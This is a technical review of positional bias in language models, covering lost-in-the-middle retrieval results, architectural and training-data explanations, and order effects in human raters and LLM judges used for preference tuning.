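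Llama 3.1 70B answered 76% of the reasoning questions correctly when it had also answered the matching retrieval question correctly, and 42% when it had not. For some models, position hardly mattered once retrieval had succeeded. Failures in the middle therefore seem to come mainly from not finding the facts, and less from being unable to reason about them.

Veseli and colleagues argue that earlier studies disagreed because their inputs differed in length relative to the model's context window. Studies that found a U-shaped curve mostly used inputs under 6,000 tokens, while one that used about 100,000 tokens did not find one. The 2023 data don't fit this explanation well. The 20 passages filled about 72% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's window and only 18% of its longer version's, yet both versions had nearly the same curve, with a large advantage for information at the start. The two may have been much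 the same network with different input limits, but relative length cannot be the whole explanation.

Other studies also find that models still do better with text near the end of long inputs. *HELMET* (2024) tested models on up to 128,000 tokens and found that they generally did best with the text nearest the end and, on long inputs, often did better with the middle than with the start. In *Prefilling-dLLM* (2026), a model that does not write strictly from left to right had perfect accuracy at every position up to 4,000 tokens, twice its training length. Beyond that, it did better with answers near the end.

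The task and the prompt matter too. *Mixing Matters* (2026) compared several types of network on the same ten documents. All of them had an advantage for material at the end of the input, but they differed for material at the beginning. Changing the layout of the prompt could alter the curve of performance by position as much as changing the type of network.

In *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual test of long documents, accuracy was lowest in the middle on word-level and paragraph-level tasks, but most models did best in the middle when restoring a missing sentence. *MGAL* suggests that opening and closing sentences are easy to confuse, while sentences in the middle contain specific facts that link them to their neighbors. An apparent effect of position in ordinary documents can therefore come from the kind of sentence that usually appears there.

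### Current models on very long inputs

Some models can find a single distinctive fact anywhere in a very long text. McKinnon (2025), in *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, inserted 20 invented snippets at even intervals into the scripts of the sitcom *Friends*, such as one in which Joey signs up for banjo lessons. With its reasoning mode off, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered all 26 questions about the snippets correctly at each of seven lengths, the longest filling 92% of its million-token window. But each fact was unique and unrelated to the others, and McKinnon did not test reworded questions or conflicting facts.

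MRCR v2 is a harder test because it includes near-duplicates. The input is a long conversation in which the user makes the same request several times, and the model has to reproduce one particular reply (*Distractor-Aware Truncation*, 2026). In the version with eight identical requests, scores on inputs of around a million tokens rose quickly during 2026. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), an article from March, lists 76% for Claude Opus 4.6, 36.6% for GPT-5.4 and 24.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI's September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 96.3% for that model and 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens. On inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, GPT-6 Astra scored 100%.

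OpenAI does not break these scores down by position, but a high average limits how large a position effect can be. If the requested replies are spread evenly through the conversation, the score is the share of correct replies, and every failure falls in the middle third, GPT-6 Astra would score about 89% in that third and GPT-5.6 Sol only 21%. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the shorter inputs, so it had no weak position on this task at those lengths, though it could have one on other tasks.

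*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes that existing measurements of position effects stop at 128,000 tokens, and that the designers of million-token networks report none.

Some tasks still produce large drops in accuracy on shorter inputs. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a school math problem at the end or in the middle of up to 64,000 tokens of other text. When that text consisted of other math problems with solutions, Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the test problems placed at the end and 8% of those placed in the middle. Its successor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, solved 100% at the end and 68% in the middle. The scores of three other recent models (GLM-5.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6) differed by at most four points between the two positions.

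When the surrounding problems had no solutions, all four recent models did worse in the middle, by 16 to 56 points depending on the model and input length. Each condition had only 50 problems, so the smaller drops are uncertain.

The drops may also be due more to similar problems nearby than to the middle position itself. A model given hundreds of unanswered problems has to identify which one to solve, and the last one is a natural choice. In the five older models that Zhang and colleagues tested, 76% of the wrong answers to problems in the middle matched the answer to a surrounding problem, compared with 22% at the end. When the surrounding text was unrelated news and Wikipedia articles, three of those five models did about equally well in the middle and at the end at every length. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that interference from similar questions could explain part of what they call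 positional sensitivity. They did not test problems at the start of the input, so their results cannot show whether the middle is especially weak or the end especially strong.

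## Does the bias come from the text or from the architecture?

The bias comes from both the text and the architecture. The architecture gives the first words of an input an initial advantage and lets the model distinguish positions. The training data then strongly influence which positions the model ends up favoring. The evidence for this comes from mathematical models, small networks and search systems. Researchers do not yet seem to have run an experiment that changes the positional regularities in the text used to pretrain a large language model.

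### How a transformer handles position

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each input token into a vector (a list of numbers) and revises the vectors in a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention gives every token a weighted average of information from the tokens available to it, with positive weights that add up to 1. The model predicts the next word from the final vector of the last token, so an earlier token affects the prediction only if its information reaches that vector.

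A causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and the tokens before it. Without the mask, a model learning to predict the next token could copy it from the input.

Position encodings give the network information about token order. ALiBi lowers the attention between two tokens by an amount that grows with their distance. RoPE, which the Llama and Qwen models use, rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle proportional to each token's position, so the comparison depends on how far apart the tokens are. Both can favor nearby tokens, but ALiBi does so much more strongly.

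A residual connection adds each layer's output to its input, so a token's own information can pass through every layer without going through attention.

Trained models also develop attention sinks, where some attention heads put most of their weight on the first token even though it usually carries little meaning. One common explanation is that the weights have to add up to 1, so a head must still put its weight somewhere when no token is relevant.

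### The case for the architecture

Suppose an input has five tokens and every token spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. The table shows what percentage of the last token's vector then comes from each token.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, attention only | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Three layers, attention only | 67 | 21 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
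| Three layers, half attention and half residual | 33 | 20 | 14 | 11 | 22 |

In a five-token sequence, a single layer produces no positional bias. With three layers, the first token makes up the largest share of the last token's final vector, because the vectors of the second, third and fourth tokens already contain some of the first token when the last token attends to them. Those vectors contain nothing from the fifth token, so its share shrinks. The residual connection restores that share, leaving the first and last tokens with the largest shares.

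Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that the drift toward the first token does not depend on even attention. They considered a network that consists only of attention layers, with no residual connections, and assumed that its weights stay within fixed bounds however many layers it has. As the number of layers grows, the first token's share of every other token's vector approaches 100%. For a token at position j, the share after t layers is at most

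C × (1 − (j − 1)ε)^t

where C and ε are constants between 0 and 1, and ε reflects the smallest amount of attention that one token can give another. If ε were 0.01, the limit for the eleventh token would fall by 10% with every layer.

The result depends on attention never being exactly zero. It also holds when each token can attend only to a fixed number of preceding tokens, though the drift is slower. If all tokens can attend to a shared prefix, the influence collects on the whole prefix. Attention sinks appear in the same places in real models, which suggests that the mask helps create them.

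Position encodings work against this drift. With ALiBi, Wu and colleagues showed that the influence of a token x places back is proportional, up to constant factors, to

(number of routes through the layers) × e^(−mx)

where m is the strength of the distance penalty. More distant tokens have more routes to the last token but pay a larger penalty. The influence peaks at a distance of about t / (e^m − 1). With m = 0.1 and 8 layers, the peak is 76 tokens back, and with 32 layers it is 304 tokens back. This curve has a single hump, so on its own it does not explain why models neglect the middle.

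Residual connections were the missing piece. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, which first appeared in February, describe each layer as a mixture:

R = (1 − λ)I + λA

Here A is the attention step, I leaves every token unchanged, and λ is the share that comes from attention. They assume that later tokens, on the whole, attend no further toward the start than earlier tokens do, which was almost exactly true in the models they checked. Under that assumption, causal masking moves influence toward the start with each layer, while stronger residual connections and encodings that favor nearby tokens move it toward the end. They also show that in an infinitely deep network, the first token takes over completely if the values of λ add up to infinity, but not if their sum is finite. Any constant λ above zero therefore leads to a takeover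 eventually, but real networks have a limited number of layers.

Herasimchyk and colleagues compared this theory with real models across 30 combinations of model and text collection. They measured each input token's influence by how much a tiny change to it altered the probability of the predicted next word. On a scale where 1 is the whole length of the input, the attention-only theory differed from the measured distribution by 0.62 on average, and the new theory by 0.09. Setting λ to one half in every layer gave a difference of 0.60, hardly better than ignoring residual connections.

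The fit is good, but it uses values of λ from trained models and, for models with RoPE, average attention patterns from those models too. It therefore cannot show how much of the pattern was there before training.

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, raises this objection and studies networks with random weights. Before training, attention has no reason to prefer one token to another, so it is roughly even, as in the five-token example. For a network with H layers and no residual connections, the influence of a token a fraction x of the way through a long input is

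ρ(x) = (ln(1/x))^(H−1) / (H − 1)!

Before training, a position's influence rises steeply toward the start of the input, and residual connections add a spike at the last token. RoPE makes no difference at this stage, because rotating random vectors leaves them just as random. Chowdhury measured influence in an untrained 24-layer network, Qwen2-0.5B, on inputs of 2,048 tokens. The ranking of positions by influence matched the theory with a correlation of 0.99, and removing RoPE left it almost unchanged.

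A curve that is high at both ends does exist before training, but its shape differs from the one in long-context tests. In the formula with residual connections, influence falls steadily from the first token to the second-to-last, and only the last token gets a spike. The fourth token also has the least influence in the five-token example. This curve would give no advantage to a relevant passage near the end of a long prompt. In the trained Qwen2-0.5B, by contrast, high influence extended over the last 10–15% of the input. The advantage that models have with passages near the end therefore seems to come mostly from training, which can also make use of position encodings.

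Chowdhury concludes that standard training does not overcome the initial bias. The ratio of the highest to the lowest influence rose from about 100 before training to about 1,000 after it. But training may have made the curve steeper because attending to the ends helped the model predict the training text. Chowdhury also argues that the learning signal is weaker for tokens in the middle, which makes the bias hard to unlearn. That may slow learning, but a transformer uses the same learned attention parameters at every position, so what it learns from the ends of an input can also help in the middle.

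*An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (Huan and Yuan, 2026) supports the more limited claim that neither causal masking nor residual connections alone are enough to produce a U-shape. Causal masking can strengthen the influence of early tokens, and residual connections can preserve the influence of the last ones.

### Influence and accuracy

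A thousandfold difference in influence does not necessarily mean a large difference in accuracy, because a model may need only a little information from a passage to answer correctly. The models that Li and colleagues tested, which are far larger than Qwen2-0.5B, lost little accuracy in English when the answer was in the middle. Neither Herasimchyk and colleagues nor Chowdhury measured retrieval, as both acknowledge.

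*Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) tested models on looking up one entry in a list of 50 pairs, and attributed much of the position bias in their accuracy to patterns in the attention weights. It traced those patterns partly to components of the tokens' vectors that rise or fall steadily with position. These models had also been trained, so the finding identifies where the bias operates but not whether it comes from the text or the architecture.

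The same difficulty affects measurements made layer by layer. Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, moved a ten-word window along a text one word at a time, so that every word appeared at every position. They then estimated how much each position contributed to the next-word prediction at each layer of GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Phi-2 and Llama 3 8B. The last two words contributed 30–40% of the total in the early layers, compared with the 20% expected from an even spread. In the final layer, almost all of the contribution came from the last word. The first two words' share was largest in the early layers, where it exceeded 25% in Llama 3 and GPT-Neo.

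This is consistent with the theory that depth favors early tokens. By the late layers, the last word's vector can contain information from all the earlier words, and the method attributes that information to the last position.

The researchers scrambled the words and found almost identical profiles (correlations above 0.99). They conclude that the pattern is internal to the model and does not depend on its input text. That is convincing, but the test can't distinguish a pattern learned in pretraining from one built into the architecture, because both would persist when the words are scrambled.

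### The case for the data

Some of the best evidence that the bias comes from the text was produced by researchers who argue for the architecture. Wu and colleagues trained small networks on sequences of eight labeled items, followed by a ninth item from the same class as at least one of the eight. The network had to give the matching label. When the match was equally likely at every position, the networks still did better with matches at the start, and this advantage grew with the number of layers. The architecture alone therefore produced a bias toward the start, but not a U-shaped one.

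When the match was always first, always in the middle or always last in training, networks with position encodings learned to favor that position. A U-shaped bias, favoring both ends, appeared only in these networks, and only when the match was sometimes first and sometimes last, but never elsewhere. Networks with a causal mask but no position encodings could learn to favor only the start.

MIT News' *Unpacking the bias of large language models* (2025) describes the U-shape in this experiment but doesn't mention that the training data was skewed toward both ends. It does say that data contributes to the bias, and it quotes Xinyi Wu's advice to fine-tune a model if its data is known to be skewed.

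Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, produced a U-shape without training on any task that favored the start. They took two tests from research on human memory and trained GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on them from random weights. They trained each network on 100,000 lists of 64 random nouns, going through the lists 25 times.

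In free recall, the network had to repeat the whole list in any order. In running span, it had to repeat only the last few nouns, with the number varying at random from one to seven, so the last noun was always needed and the seventh from the end only one time in seven. In a third version, it had to give both answers.

| Training task | Which nouns the task requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Free recall | All equally | Near-perfect recall, usually starting with the first noun |
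| Running span | The last one to seven | Better recall near the end |
| Both | All, with extra weight on the end | U-shaped accuracy in both GPT-2 networks; almost no errors in Llama |

The networks made hardly any errors in free recall, so the primacy effect there describes where they tended to start. It did not come from the order of the training answers, which the researchers had shuffled. With both tasks, it became a difference in accuracy for the GPT-2 networks. Llama still recalled nearly everything, but sometimes began from the start of the list and sometimes from the end. A larger network can evidently have the same tendency without the errors.

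Running span explains the recency effect because the task requires recent words more often. Free recall gives all positions equal weight, so the preference for the start must have another cause. Salvatore and colleagues therefore gave the same task to two networks of different design. A recurrent network, which reads a list one item at a time and must retain earlier items as it reads, showed strong primacy. T5, whose encoder has no causal mask, showed none and was about equally likely to begin anywhere. This suggests that reading in one direction causes the preference for the start, although the two networks also differ in many other ways.

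The researchers then disrupted attention sinks by randomly switching off attention in layers where the first token received, on average, more than 80% of the attention in some part of the mechanism. In free recall, performance fell most at the first noun and the primacy effect disappeared. The GPT-2 networks also lost their U-shape in the combined task, while running span hardly changed.

Switching off attention in a whole layer removes much more than the sink. In a check on this, disrupting attention at the first token harmed recall along the entire list, whereas disrupting it at other positions harmed recall only locally. The sink therefore seems to help the network recall the list as a whole, and primacy may be a side effect.

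A further test was closer to ordinary language modeling. The networks were given a list of symbols, then a short stretch of it again, which they had to continue. When the stretch was equally likely to come from anywhere in the list, accuracy was high at every position. Adding extra questions about the end of the list produced a U-shaped accuracy curve in GPT-2 and a much weaker one in Llama. The uniform case shows that the architecture's initial bias need not reduce accuracy if the task gives every position equal weight.

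### Moving the evidence in search systems

Search systems provide a stronger test of whether the bias comes from the text, because researchers can move the evidence within a document and change almost nothing else. A dense retriever turns the question and each document into vectors, then ranks the documents by how similar their vectors are to the question's. Dense retrievers often favor documents with the relevant passage near the beginning. Many of them have no causal mask, so the mask cannot be the only cause of the bias.

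In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) had GPT-4o-mini write questions that could each be answered from only one part of a Wikipedia article (the beginning, middle or end). Three other models checked the questions. The researchers then trained eight language models as retrievers on four sets of about 41,000 examples each. In three sets, the evidence was always in the same part of the article, and the fourth set was split equally among the three parts. Some of the eight models had causal masks and others didn't, and they used several kinds of position encoding.

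In all eight, the bias followed the training data. After training on beginnings, Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.672 on questions about the start of a passage and 0.407 on questions about text far into a passage. After training on ends, it scored 0.415 and 0.702, respectively. (The score measures ranking quality, with a maximum of 1.)

Yu and colleagues summarize the effect as positional sensitivity, which is 1 minus the ratio of the lowest score at any position to the highest. The table lists this value for three of the models after each kind of training.

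| Model | Beginning | Middle | End | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer | 0.304 | 0.236 | 0.331 | 0.143 |
| GPT-2-medium | 0.592 | 0.233 | 0.431 | 0.080 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.395 | 0.283 | 0.409 | 0.068 |

Across the eight models, balanced data cut sensitivity by 57–87% compared with the worst of the three skewed sets and by 39–76% compared with the least harmful. Real training data are rarely as skewed as any of the three, so balancing them would probably reduce sensitivity by less.

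The models had some positional biases before this training, and the data could reverse them. In Qwen3-0.6B, removing the last third of a document before training changed the document's vector far more than removing the first third (0.102 against 0.014). After training on beginnings, removing the first third changed it most (0.257 against 0.029).

A further experiment tested the architecture's contribution by removing the position encodings from BERT, which has no causal mask, and repeating the training. BERT still worked as a retriever, but skewed data no longer gave it a preference for either end of a document, because it had no usable information about position. A version of TinyLlama without position encodings did learn the bias, probably because its causal mask and the way it builds a document's vector still provide some information about order.

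Retrievers that favor the beginnings of documents can score higher on ordinary tests. On FEVER, a fact-checking collection whose evidence is mostly near the start of documents, retrievers trained on beginnings averaged 0.491, while those trained on balanced positions averaged 0.357. On SciFact, where the evidence is more spread out, the balanced retrievers did better, by 0.393 to 0.351.

### Where a fact stands in a training document

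The position of a fact in training text can also affect whether a model can recall it later. This differs from overlooking part of an input, because the model has to answer without the document in its input.

Saito, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Where is the answer?*, fine-tuned chat models on 2,385 Wikipedia summaries of films from 2023, together with questions and answers about most of the films, and then asked the models about 500 of the remaining films. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers, by which sentence of the summary contained the fact.

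| Model | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 40.9 | 6.3 | 8.1 | 11.7 | 11.6 | 10.7 |
| Llama-2 70B | 65.3 | 27.2 | 24.4 | 27.8 | 22.5 | 22.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 67.6 | 21.3 | 27.2 | 28.3 | 22.5 | 23.9 |

Accuracy drops sharply after the first sentence and does not recover at the end. Part of the drop may come from content, since first sentences tend to contain simple facts such as who made a film. But when new models were trained on summaries with the first sentence moved later, questions about that sentence became harder to answer the further back it was. The same happened with invented lists of the languages people speak, where the facts differed only in position.

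The models had learned the text, since they could reproduce the summaries almost perfectly when given the preceding sentences. But the later a sentence appeared in the training text, the less likely they were to produce it from the title alone. Saito and colleagues suggest that a model learning to predict the next word comes to rely on all the preceding text as a cue, which a question does not contain. Replacing some input tokens with random ones during training, which makes the exact cue less reliable, raised Llama-2 7B's accuracy on second sentences from 6.3% to 26.9%.

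This bias seems to come from the task of predicting each word from those before it, so it fits neither account neatly. The order of the text matters, but the effect can occur even when the important facts don't come first. If pretraining works the same way, models may recall the facts in a news story's lead more easily than those further down, regardless of what they learn about the importance of leads.

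### How far the accounts conflict

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, because each side's result depended on both the training data and the architecture. Wu and colleagues got a U-shape only with skewed data, and Salvatore and colleagues got primacy only with a network that reads in one direction. The BERT experiment shows the same dependence in a retriever.

The main disagreement is over how much the architecture limits what training can do. Chowdhury expects the bias to persist unless training specifically targets it. In retrievers, fine-tuning on about 41,000 balanced examples removed most of it. The two results concern different tasks, and balanced examples are arguably a form of targeted training. Still, if moderate fine-tuning can reverse the bias, the architecture is better described as setting a starting point for training than a limit on it.

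The architectural account also has trouble explaining lead bias in news when the input contains more than one article. Causal masking favors the start of the whole input, so a summarizer given two articles would need to recognize where the second begins in order to favor its opening. When Chowdhury joined excerpts from different documents without any separator, the untrained network's influence curve ran smoothly across the boundaries, while the trained network's curve had sharp spikes there. A preference for the opening of a later article must therefore be at least partly learned.

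It is uncertain how much of this carries over to web-scale pretraining. The memory experiments used lists of unrelated nouns, and the researchers chose how often each position mattered. Nobody has established how often the next word in web text depends on the start, middle or end of a long document. The experiments show that a mixture of demands on memory can produce a U-shape, but they cannot show that this mixture occurs in ordinary text. Salvatore and colleagues say that other mixtures might also produce a U-shape. It is also unclear what happens at larger scales, since a network with a billion parameters already made almost no errors on the nouns.

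Retrievers are also an imperfect guide to chat models. The eight retrievers had at most 1.1 billion parameters and had to compress each document into one vector, which could keep only some of its content. A chat model can attend to any part of its input as it writes. The researchers also changed only the fine-tuning data, when pretraining may already have given the models a positional bias.

A direct test would be to pretrain the same network on three versions of the same web documents, with sections in original, random and reverse order. The reversed version would help separate the effect of position from that of coherence, as reversed articles did for the news summarizers that Grenander and colleagues trained.

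## Do the people and models who rate answers have position biases of their own?

Preference tuning trains a model on the judgments of human raters or LLM judges. LLM judges often favor an answer because it comes first or last. Human raters may do the same, but the measured effect is small. Developers can cancel most of this bias by varying the order of the answers. Varying the order doesn't correct for raters who check only the start of the source or give too much weight to the opening of each answer. There is little direct evidence on how common these habits are.

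### Order effects in human judgment

The psychologist Solomon Asch read people a list of traits describing an unnamed person (*Forming Impressions of Personality*, 1946). One group heard "intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious", and another heard the same words in reverse. The group that heard the good traits first formed the better impression. Asch thought that people formed an impression from the early words and interpreted the later ones to fit it. This effect depends on the order within a single description, so a rater subject to it would give extra weight to the opening of an answer.

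Carney and Banaji (2012), in *First Is Best*, studied how the order of options affects choice. They approached 207 people at a Boston train station, placed two similar pieces of bubble gum on a clipboard one after the other, and let each person keep one. Of the people told to choose within about a second, 62% took the first piece, compared with 51% of those told to think about it. With only about a hundred people in each group, this difference could be due to chance.

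The other two experiments had similar results. A timed association test showed a preference for whichever salesperson, team or convicted criminal came first, but people's stated preferences showed no reliable effect. The study included criminals to rule out the possibility that coming first merely strengthens people's existing reactions. People associated the first criminal more with parole, although only 31 people took part. Raters of model output give stated, considered judgments, so these results suggest that order matters most when raters are in a hurry.

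Order effects can also favor later options. Carney and Banaji mention earlier studies that found no effect or a preference for the last option. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (Wang and Pananjady, 2022) reviews contests in which judges score candidates one at a time and later candidates tend to rank higher. In figure skating, performing one place later raises a skater's percentile by 2% on average. This may be because judges score cautiously until they know how good the field is. In an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, people compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody gave position as a reason.

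The psychology research is a good reason to look for order effects in raters, but it can't be used to predict their direction, because a rater comparing two answers on a screen can reread both, while a skating judge has to score each performance before seeing the next.

### People who rate model output

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) published *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a set of human comparisons collected for training reward models at Nvidia. Usually three to five people judged each pair of answers. They could not choose a tie, but they could reject both answers as invalid. In the combined judgments, the second answer was ahead in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, a difference of 5.1 percentage points. Much of the difference came from slight preferences, with the second answer rated "slightly better" in 18.5% of tasks and the first in 14.8%.

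Wang and colleagues offer two explanations. Stronger models may have written more of the second answers, or the answer people read last may have made a stronger impression. The same people also gave each answer its own helpfulness score, and the second answer scored higher in 39.3% of tasks, against 33.9% for the first. This would be expected if the second answers were better. But the raters could see both answers while scoring, so a recency effect could have influenced these scores too. Showing each pair to some raters in the opposite order would distinguish the two explanations.

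Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, measured human order bias by showing each pair of answers in both orders and counting how often a rater chose the same slot both times. The rate was 20% for people and 32% for Vicuna, an early open chat model. Each figure counts only the more common direction, either first slot both times or second slot both times. A rater choosing at random would pick the first slot both times on about 25% of pairs, which is more than the human rate. People may have chosen the other slot twice almost as often, which would make them inconsistent but not biased toward either slot, or almost never, which would show a clear bias toward one. The published figure doesn't show which of these happened, so it is weak evidence of an order bias in people.

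Order can more easily influence a judgment that the rater holds loosely. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI answers and then explain their choice. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the chosen one. People failed to notice 91% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant chose an answer explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer for its "specific and accurate information".

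The explanation page showed only one answer, so some people may have forgotten which of the two unfamiliar texts they had picked, even if they had good reasons for the choice.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for people who had rated nearly identical exchanges more than once. In one collection, scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 136 of 683 such pairs. One person gave the same greeting and reply scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Neither study measured the effect of order, but both suggest that many ratings could change for small reasons.

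### How often order decides an LLM judge's verdict

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports the broadest recent measurements, from tests of 21 LLM judges in March and April 2026. It measures each judge's position bias as the distance between one half and the share of wins that went to the first slot. The bias was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It was largest, at 0.192, for the small model Qwen 3 8B, which gave about 69% of wins to one slot. The published figures do not show which slot each judge favored.

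A judge with no overall lean toward either position can still depend on order, if it picks the first answer in both orders on some pairs and the second answer in both orders on others. Norman and colleagues therefore also counted how often a verdict changed when they swapped the answers. The median rate across 16 judges was 9% of pairs in MT-Bench, a set of general chat questions, and 17% in JudgeBench, a harder set with objectively correct answers. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were exceptions and changed their verdicts less often on the harder set.

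Asking a judge the same question again with the answers in the same order does not reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B had the largest bias of any judge, yet its repeated verdicts were almost perfectly consistent (a reliability of 0.992, where 1 is perfect).

The researchers turned off the models' built-in reasoning to keep the judges comparable. Reasoning reduced position effects in several of Li and colleagues' tests, so the same judges might show smaller effects with it on. All 21 models are older than the current GPT-6 and Claude 5 generations.

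Older models sometimes showed much stronger position bias. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalyzed choices that models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B made between human-written and model-written descriptions of the same product, research paper or film. Across 27 runs, the order of the two texts determined the choice for between 8% and 84% of the items, with a median of 40%. Llama 3.1 70B chose the first text 92% of the time in one run, and GPT-3.5 chose the second text 89% of the time in another. When GPT-3.5 repeated that comparison the same day, it chose the first text about half the time.

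Raters' consistency also depends on how much the answers differ in quality. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested 12 judges on more than 100,000 comparisons and found that verdicts became more consistent as the quality gap widened. Order therefore has the most influence when answers are similar in quality, which is also when a developer most needs a rater's judgment.

### The favored slot depends on the task and the layout

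The same model can favor the first answer in one study and the second in another. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favored the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In Zarei and colleagues' study of summary judging, published in November 2026, it favored the second summary.

That study used 200 science articles from the *Guardian* and tested two prompt layouts, with the article either before or after the two summaries. The researchers first had four models revise their summaries to about 10% of the article's length, because the judges tended to prefer longer summaries. Four judges then compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in each layout, in both orders, and could not call a tie. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which each judge chose the same slot both times.

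| Judge | Article first: 1st slot | Article first: 2nd slot | Article last: 1st slot | Article last: 2nd slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3 | 1.0 | 7.2 | 25.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7 | 17.3 | 10.2 | 35.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4 | 11.7 | 8.4 | 40.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3 | 5.9 | 11.3 | 12.3 |

The order of the summaries determined the judge's choice in 24% to 53% of the pairs, depending on the judge and the layout. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favored the summary next to the article, although the margin for GPT-OSS-120b with the article last was only one point. When the article moved from the beginning to the end, DeepSeek-V3.1 went from a very strong preference for the first summary to a clear preference for the second. A developer who always uses the same layout could easily mistake the resulting preference for a permanent feature of the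 judge.

Zarei and colleagues suggest that a judge relies on position when it cannot tell which summary is better. This fits the earlier finding about close calls. But the pairs on which judges changed their verdicts were hardly more alike than the others, with an average similarity in meaning of 0.876 against 0.868. This comparison is weak evidence either way, because two summaries can use similar words and still differ in quality, for example if one contains a wrong number.

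The researchers then asked the judges about informativeness, consistency, coherence and fluency separately, allowed ties, and had them write an analysis before deciding. When the judges assessed these four qualities separately, allowing ties and writing an analysis together reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44–65%. The improvement over an ordinary forced choice was less consistent. Disagreement fell from 48.6% to 27.8% for GPT-5-mini with the article last, but rose from 28.0% to 36.0% for GPT-4o-mini with the article first. The judges called a tie in both orders on more than half of the comparisons and named the same winner in both orders on only 9–29%.

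The judges disagreed with themselves most about informativeness, which depends on the important facts each summary keeps. The median disagreement was 42.7% for informativeness and 4.0% for fluency. LLM judges are therefore least reliable on the criterion most relevant to lead bias.

Scoring one answer at a time does not entirely avoid position bias. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, gave judges a single answer and a list of possible scores with descriptions, then changed the order of the list. When the list has five scores and each appears equally often in every place, an unbiased judge would choose each place 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, GPT-OSS-20B chose the first place 27.8% of the time and Gemma-3-27B chose the last 31.4% of the time. Reordering the list changed which answer scored highest for 15–41% of prompts. Averaging over a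 few random orders helped the judges with strong biases, and five orders gave about 85% of the gain from ten.

### Why randomizing the order mostly works

Suppose answer A has a higher reward than answer B by an amount d. In the Bradley–Terry model, a rater prefers A with probability σ(d), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x). An order effect γ can be added as a bonus for whichever answer comes first:

P(first preferred) = σ(d + γ)

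Here d is the reward of the first answer minus that of the second. A positive γ means that the rater favors the first slot, and a negative γ means that the rater favors the second. When A comes first, the rater prefers it with probability σ(d + γ). When A comes second, the rater prefers B with probability σ(−d + γ), and therefore prefers A with probability σ(d − γ). If each order is equally likely, the average chance of preferring A is

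½[σ(d + γ) + σ(d − γ)] = ½ + sinh d / [2(cosh d + cosh γ)]

The function sinh d has the same sign as d, while cosh γ is always positive and grows as γ moves away from zero in either direction. The average is therefore above one half whenever A is really preferred. A larger order effect brings the average closer to one half but cannot take it past that point, whichever slot the rater favors.

The table works this out for d = 0.5.

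| | No order effect | γ = 0.1 | γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A preferred when shown first | 0.622 | 0.646 | 0.881 |
| A preferred when shown second | 0.622 | 0.599 | 0.269 |
| Average | 0.622 | 0.622 | 0.575 |

With γ = 0.1, averaging barely changes the preference. The human comparisons in *HelpSteer2-Preference* are probably close to this case. If the second answers were no better than the first, and most pairs were closely matched, the 5.1-point difference would correspond to a γ of about −0.13.

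With γ = 1.5, raters still prefer A on average, but less strongly. A reward model fitted to the average win rate of 0.575 would learn a reward difference of 0.30 instead of the true 0.5, and a developer would need nearly three times as many comparisons to establish that A is better. Without randomization, the result could be wrong, since A would win only 27% of the time if it always came second.

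Randomizing the order of answers works because training uses many comparisons. A single contest, as Wang and Pananjady point out, must still use one particular order, and a contestant who gets a bad place in it has no second chance. Order can likewise make the label on a single pair of answers wrong, but over thousands of pairs these errors mostly cancel, provided the order doesn't depend on the answers. The usual kind of reward model also scores each answer separately, without information about its position, so it cannot learn a preference for the first position itself.

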